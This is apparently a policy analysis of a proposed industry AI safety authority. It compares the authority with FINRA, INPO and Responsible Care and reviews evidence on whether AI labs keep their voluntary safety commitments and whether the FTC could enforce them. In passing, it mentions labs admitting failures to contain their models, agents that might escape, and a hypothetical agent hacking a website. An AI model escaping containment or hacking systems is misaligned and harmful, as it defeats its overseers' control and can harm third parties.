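Certification would come too late for the first audits under the accord. The signatories are due to hire their auditors by the end of December, before the authority could certify anyone, even if it launches on time. It would then have to accept the auditors the labs had already picked or tell the labs, its own founders, to replace them.

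### What the planners had not settled

The working group did not expect to evaluate Meta or many developers of open models in the first round. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and a developer whose model later qualified for evaluation might come under its standards. But nobody has explained how the authority would bind a company that never joined. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and Cohere's chief executive has accused the leading labs of forming a cartel.

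The planners were still discussing whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI, the government institute, already does so, and under a voluntary administration scheme, companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI could handle increasingly complex tests with its existing resources and wanted to add to those resources. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months in the job, Kahn reports.

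Testing by both CAISI and the authority could help a lab catch more problems, but it could also delay a release or let the lab choose between two results. If each took 30 days in turn, the release would be delayed by two months. If they tested at the same time and disagreed, someone would have to decide whose result counted, and the reports don't identify who that would be.

The September accounts describe no enforcement powers. A body that certifies auditors could withdraw an auditor's certificate, but that would punish the auditor, not the lab.

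The people under discussion for the top jobs included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. ETV Bharat says the labs had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. According to 李, the labs had not yet formally approached everyone on the list.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. Both know the subject well, but Barnes would be advising on rules for outside testers while running one, METR, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The authority would need conflict-of-interest rules before it hired anyone, because most people with the right expertise have worked for a lab, an evaluator or both.

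As of December 2026, none of the three labs is known to have launched the authority, and the most detailed accounts still date from late September. The plan is not yet behind schedule, since the labs hoped to start at the end of the year or early in 2027.

### FINRA: a private body with public power

FINRA's members pay for it, but American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The SEC must approve FINRA's rules and can add to them or delete them. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

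If a brokerage firm refuses to pay a $5 million FINRA fine, FINRA can expel it, and the firm then loses the legal right to do most of its business. If the labs' authority fined a member $5 million, the lab could resign the same day and go on selling its models. FINRA's power over a large firm comes from the legal consequence of expulsion, which the labs' authority could not create through its own rules.

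Thomas, who favours a body of this type, argues that only legislation can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. The stalled executive order might therefore have given the authority official standing and a supervisor, but not FINRA's power over its members.

FINRA also shows that legal power does not guarantee tough enforcement. Its board has 12 public members and 10 from industry, yet Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it. A former head of enforcement said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than proper compliance. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities litigation and whose clients may gain from a stricter regulator. In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the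 label.

Small fines would be a bigger problem for labs. If an extra month of testing cost a lab $300 million in lost sales, and the authority caught one breach in four, the fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion to make obeying cheaper. A private authority is unlikely to collect that much from a member that can leave. Blocking the release would be a more practical penalty, but that also requires legal power.

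### INPO: peer review with a regulator behind it

The American nuclear industry has come closer to making self-regulation work without a law that compels membership. Its utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' position after the accident, when one more disaster at the worst-run plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them.

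INPO sends teams of inspectors to each plant, including experienced staff from other utilities. They watch the operators, compare what they see with INPO's standards, and give the plant a rating. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but presents them at a meeting of the utilities' chief executives, so the head of a badly run company has to face his peers. The industry's mutual insurer expects its members to belong to INPO and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Federal law also ties the utilities together financially by requiring the owners of other reactors to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

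Rees doesn't credit peer pressure alone. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the underlying problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then issued a blunt criticism of the company's management, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism carried much more weight once the government had shut the plant, which INPO had no power to do.

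Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission tightened its own rules in the same years, and their effects are hard to separate.

Like nuclear utilities, AI labs are already partly affected by what happens to one another. The June order against Anthropic's models led OpenAI to accept limits on its own launch within weeks. But in INPO's early years most utilities sold power in separate territories, so they lost little by letting another company's engineers inspect their control rooms. Google's engineers could not inspect Anthropic without learning secrets worth billions. The authority would have to use independent evaluators instead, who can't shame a chief executive the way other chief executives can.

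Insurance is easier to copy. If each member of the authority had to pay up to $1 billion towards damage that any other member's model caused, each would have a direct interest in whether the others' audits were honest, and a lab with poor controls would find it hard to join. The reported plan includes no such arrangement.

### Responsible Care: standards without sanctions

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with weaker enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation worldwide. About five years later, the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept its principles and follow its codes on issues such as pollution and accident prevention. In the early years they largely reported on their own progress.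 The association did not publish each company's results or expel companies that fell behind.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. They used this comparison to study which companies had joined and whether members then improved faster than non-members.

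King and Lenox found that members tended to pollute more than comparable non-members. The industry was getting cleaner, but members improved no faster than the rest and, by some of the study's estimates, more slowly. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

An invented example shows why a programme like this can attract the wrong members. Suppose joining costs $20 million in fees and paperwork. A careless company with a bad reputation gains $50 million in goodwill by joining, while a careful one with a good reputation gains only $10 million. If nobody checks compliance, the careless company joins and the careful one stays out. If inspectors make every member meet the standard, and doing so costs the careless company another $100 million, it stays out or reforms. Customers can then treat membership as evidence that a company meets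 the standard, which may make joining worth the fee for a careful company.

The study has limits as a guide to AI because it measured routine pollution, most of which harms other people. An explosion also wrecks the company's own plant, and a later paper by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found fewer accidents at members' plants. So an unenforced standard may help where a company already has its own reasons to be careful. Labs want to stop their agents from escaping, but they have much less to gain from delaying a profitable model that might help a stranger make a weapon.

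The authority's three founding labs had some of the most complete frameworks in METR's comparison, so they are not obviously poor performers. But all three have admitted failures to contain their models, and OpenAI in particular has a reputation to repair. It would be unwise to treat their membership as proof of good conduct before anyone has checked how they behave.

### What the labs' authority has and lacks

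The plan as reported looks more like Responsible Care with better auditors than like FINRA.

| Feature | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in its early years | Labs' authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to belong | The law requires it | Insurance and shared risk | Membership of the trade association | Reputation; terms of membership unsettled |
| Who checks | FINRA's staff | INPO's staff and people from other utilities | Mainly the companies themselves | Certified outside auditors; own tests undecided |
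| Penalty | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | Bad ratings, higher premiums, pressure from other chief executives | None in practice | Not set out |
| Government behind it | The SEC controls its rules | A regulator that can shut plants | No public supervisor of the programme | None |

The certified auditors improve on the chemical industry's early arrangements, if they can see what they need. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest contracts that tie several years of funding to several years of access, so that a lab can't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that a lab uses only internally. An authority could make these contracts a condition of membership from its first day, without any new law.

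Funding is a harder problem. Hassabis would have industry fund most of the body. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let labs pay for shared testing equipment but would not let industry money fund the people who define "safe". Thomas would instead put a levy on the companies that supply computing power, so that no single lab's contribution matters much. Either plan would be better than direct payments from three founders, who could together cut off funding to an authority that criticized them.

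The authority also needs a way to penalize its members, but this creates an antitrust problem. Courts and regulators are most suspicious of agreements like those the labs would need, to fine members or make them hold back a model that fails a test. FINRA can discipline competing brokerages because Congress gave it that role and the SEC oversees how it uses it. If the authority lacks similar backing, its lawyers will probably advise it to rely on guidance and certificates, which are least likely to change what a reluctant lab does.

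The US government currently offers little help. The Super Intelligence Force that Trump set up in the autumn has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The force is considering whether existing liability laws could apply to AI companies (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). A draft House bill would put independent auditing organisations under CAISI and fine large developers that broke its rules, but Congress has not passed it (National Law Review, *Tug of War*, 2026). For labs that sell in Europe, the nearest equivalent to the nuclear regulator is the European Commission, which can take a model off the market.

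There is still a case for starting now, because a private body could develop test methods and train auditors while Congress debates, and lawmakers could adopt the parts that worked. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was less hopeful and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another organisation. The chemical industry's experience supports that suspicion. Hassabis's original plan at least included a step that would make the tests compulsory.

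The authority may first gain some force through state law. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*. If Illinois accepted only auditors certified by the authority, even labs that hadn't joined would have to deal with it. The state would then have a strong reason to ask who sits on the authority's board, since three of the audited companies would have founded the body that approves their auditors.

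## Whether labs keep their commitments

The planned authority's lack of penalties would matter less if labs already kept their voluntary promises. Researchers have tried to find out whether labs do, mostly by comparing the commitments they signed with what they have since published.

### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using excerpts from the original text. For example, the promise to protect model weights becomes three indicators: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

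A company got a point if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

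| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks |
| Public reporting about models | 64% | All 16 companies reported what their models can do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government |
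| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every type of risk listed |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | No company got full marks, unless Palantir did |

There are two figures for model weights because the paper's text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, while its table gives Palantir full marks. Protecting weights ranks last with either figure.

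The top score also needs correcting because a company that makes no audio or images automatically got four points, as many as Apple earned in total. The eight companies that do make them still averaged 84%, so this was the best-kept commitment even without the automatic points.

Small differences between companies' scores, such as the one point between OpenAI and Anthropic, mean little. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of their 480 decisions, or about seven per company. The 21-point gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large for such disagreement to explain.

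### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. On 19 February, just after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the 16 original signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. By November, there were 20 signatories, and eight had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories: MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI.

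These tests can give different results. Meta passes the second because it published a framework in the month it was due, but Midas still counted it as falling short. Depending on the test, 60% of signatories had kept the Seoul promise by late 2025, or fewer than half had when it fell due.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied a third test, scoring the contents of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the highest mark given on each criterion would have scored 54%.

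A lab could do everything in its framework and still score 18%, so these percentages don't measure compliance. But they are relevant to the Seoul promise, which required companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", without measurable conditions.

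Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A lab that has promised only to consider a pause can keep its promise by discussing one and deciding against it.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The broadest assessment of 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent them a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in six areas, which covered 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

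| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Safety framework | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B− | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B− | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D− (0.88) | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | No |
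| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D− | No |

The overall grades are a poor measure of whether companies keep their word, because they cover many things companies never promised. Indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Reviewers also failed xAI on current harms, citing reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. Such harms are a good reason to lower a company's safety grade, but they have little to do with the Seoul commitments.

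The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

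### What the scores can show

Under the White House study's method, a lab that keeps its model weights on isolated machines and vets everyone with access would score zero on protecting weights if it published nothing about these measures. A lab that lets hundreds of employees copy the weights could score full marks if it published an impressive page about its security.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a lab has good reason to keep its security arrangements private. The Future of Life Institute avoided grading how well companies protect their model weights because they disclose so little about it. It also could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were true.

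A lab that promised to publish a framework and hasn't done so has broken its promise, and outsiders can check this. They can see that Mistral has no public framework without knowing what happens inside the company. The Seoul findings are therefore stronger evidence of broken promises than the low scores for protecting weights, since a lab could protect its weights without disclosing how.

A company can also look bad by being candid. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents. xAI did not answer the survey, and the institute found no information on its policy. OpenAI's answer is worrying, but outsiders can at least criticise it and ask for a change.

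Scores can also miss promises that labs have withdrawn. If a lab makes ten promises, keeps six and deletes the other four from its framework, anyone who checks only the new version will find that it kept every promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that labs can make such changes unilaterally. A fair assessment would have to score old versions too. Stelling and colleagues note that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a weaker promise.

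### Three disputed promises

Eight of the White House signatories have published accounts of how they met their commitments. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. They disagree with some of the other companies' claims.

In 2023 Meta promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. It said it had done this by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers gave it credit for public reporting but did not count publication as information sharing. Their reading fits the purpose of the promise better, because the promise also covers ways around safeguards, and a company would be unwise to publish a working jailbreak. Meta's reading is still possible, since rivals and officials can read what it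 publishes. The disagreement had little effect on Meta's score for information sharing, which was 75%, helped by its membership of the Frontier Model Forum.

The 2023 text commits companies to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which reward people for finding flaws. Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty programme meant to prevent AI-powered cyber threats, but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its own AI systems. The text's precise wording made this gap easy to find. Unlike Meta's case, this dispute is about facts, and Salesforce could settle it by adding one sentence to the programme's rules.

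Mistral and Zhipu both promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but neither had done so by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. Zhipu described some of its practices in a Future of Life Institute survey. Reviewers gave it some credit for having a dedicated safety team but criticised it for leaving the most serious risks to government guidance. Mistral did not answer the survey, and the institute reports that its leaders play down the risks from frontier models. That might explain why Mistral considers a framework unnecessary, but not why it promised one. Despite missing the deadline, Mistral was able to join a later pledge, the Paris Call, in November 2026.

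Outsiders have also had to ask companies directly about their progress on the White House commitments. MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories in 2024, and all but Inflection replied, according to Wang and colleagues. That December, the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a legal research institute at New York University, emailed Amazon's press office for a statement on the company's progress. Outsiders would not have to make these requests if a pledge required each signatory to publish a report after six months, as Wang and colleagues suggest.

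### What makes a promise costly to break

A bad reputation has done the worst performers little harm so far. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the July index and received a failing grade, but less than three months later Elon Musk signed the White House accord alongside the heads of better-rated labs. Poor grades may still matter inside companies. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller framework, but legal deadlines in Europe and the United States were approaching at the same time, so the index may have played no part in the improvement.

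Customers can make a lab's public commitment legally binding by writing it into a contract. A bank that buys access to a model, for example, could require outside testing before each major update, and could leave or sue if the lab skipped a test. Most individual users don't have this power, and neither do people harmed by a model they never used.

Investors can sue a company that misled them about something important. A lab that falsely tells investors an independent auditor checks its models takes a much bigger legal risk than one that makes the same false claim in a speech. This risk matters more as labs turn to the stock market, as Anthropic did with its November filing.

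Staff are often the first to know when a lab breaks a promise, and they can object, resign or tell a regulator if they feel safe doing so. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, although its policy was reasonable on paper.

Outside auditors increase the chance that someone discovers a breach, but discovery harms the lab only if the news reaches someone who can act on it. The White House accord requires the auditor to report to the board, not to the public. A board that wants to release a profitable model could keep a critical audit private.

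### Could the FTC enforce the White House accord?

The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who act reasonably and if it matters to their decisions. This applies even when the company made the statement voluntarily. For example, a shop that advertises a money-back guarantee can't refuse to give refunds just because it didn't have to offer the guarantee.

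The accord gives the FTC a weak basis for such a case. AI Central notes that the accord uses "should" throughout, and a statement that companies should have an auditor is not a claim that any of them has one. The closing statement that the companies are "committed" to these steps helps the FTC only a little, because the steps are so loosely defined.

The December agreement is more specific. According to Reuters, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. A company with no auditor in January has clearly missed the deadline, but it is harder to establish whether it has deceived anyone.

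| Statement | Who made it | Strength of an FTC case if a company has no auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Companies "should" have an external auditor or evaluator | The signatories, in the accord | Very weak, because this is closer to a recommendation than a factual claim |
| The companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December | The White House, after a meeting | Weak to moderate: the promise is clear, but the words are not the company's own, and customers may not have relied on them |
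| "An independent auditor monitors our models" | A company, on a page for business customers | Strong, because this is a false statement of fact that could affect a sale |

The third case would be just as strong without the accord. The accord is legally useful mostly because it encourages companies to make specific claims about themselves, which the FTC can then test. A company could avoid this risk by signing the accord but not advertising any such claims.

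Even a successful case might not cost a lab much at first. The FTC usually responds to a first deception with an order that restricts the company's future conduct, and large fines come only if the company breaks the order. Facebook, now Meta, paid nothing when it settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises, then paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated the resulting order.

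The claim that the accord is enforceable is therefore mostly wrong for its text, but partly right for what companies tell customers about it.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered a request for comment, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The investigation began before the accord, so the companies' conduct under the accord can't have prompted it.

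Later that autumn the FTC sent subpoenas to both labs, which a spokesperson confirmed. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an unnamed source, reports that the FTC wants marketing materials and documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC reportedly also plans to question top executives and send demands to other AI companies. AI Central adds that the FTC intends to question METR, which investigated some of the incidents. If evaluators have to hand over what they learn inside a lab, labs may become more cautious about inviting them.

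The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is comparing what the labs told customers with what they did. But the FTC could bring a case without finding a broken promise, because a practice can be "unfair" if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If an agent hacked a website, the FTC might consider whether its maker had acted unfairly, even if the maker had never mentioned safety.

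When *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported on the investigation, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow. The subpoenas are demands for evidence, not findings. Separately, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the day before Engadget reported the subpoenas.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force. Members of the task force met the signatories in December to set the accord's deadlines, so he is well placed to know what the companies agreed to. But he also belongs to an administration that has presented the accord as a success, which could make it awkward for him to accuse a signatory of breaking it.

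### Which promises companies kept most often

Companies most often kept promises to join a group or to publish information that also helps them sell products. All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, and all belonged to the same government consortium, which fulfilled their promise to join a forum for sharing information. The companies were much less likely to show that they protected model weights, paid outsiders to find flaws or tested for every listed risk.

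How precisely a promise is worded does not explain this pattern well. The promise to include AI systems in existing bounty programmes was fairly precise, but no more than seven of the 16 companies earned the point for it. Twelve earned the point for the vague promise to advance AI safety research, since almost any research counts, but none did for the equally vague promise to help citizens understand AI. Precise wording makes a breach easier to prove, as in Salesforce's case, but it does not necessarily make companies more likely to comply.

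Cost fits the record better, especially after subtracting what a company gains from keeping a commitment. A report on what a model can do also advertises the model, and joining a consortium costs little. Securing weights against insiders costs money and slows researchers down. The fit is imperfect. Half the White House signatories scored zero on bounties and eight Seoul signatories had no published framework, although a bounty programme and a framework are both inexpensive for companies of this size.

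The White House data can't show the effect of outside checks, because none of the eight commitments included any. The Seoul promise had a public deadline, and four large companies published in the month it was due, which suggests that public deadlines help. Eight others ignored the deadline, so making it public was not enough on its own.

Cost is the best of the three explanations, but the evidence for it is weak. Protecting model weights is expensive, but companies also keep that work secret, so the low score could reflect either poor security or a sensible decision not to disclose it. The best scorers are also among the richest companies, which can afford both more safety work and more people to write about it. The scores also can't show that a pledge changed what a company did. Companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed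 in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.
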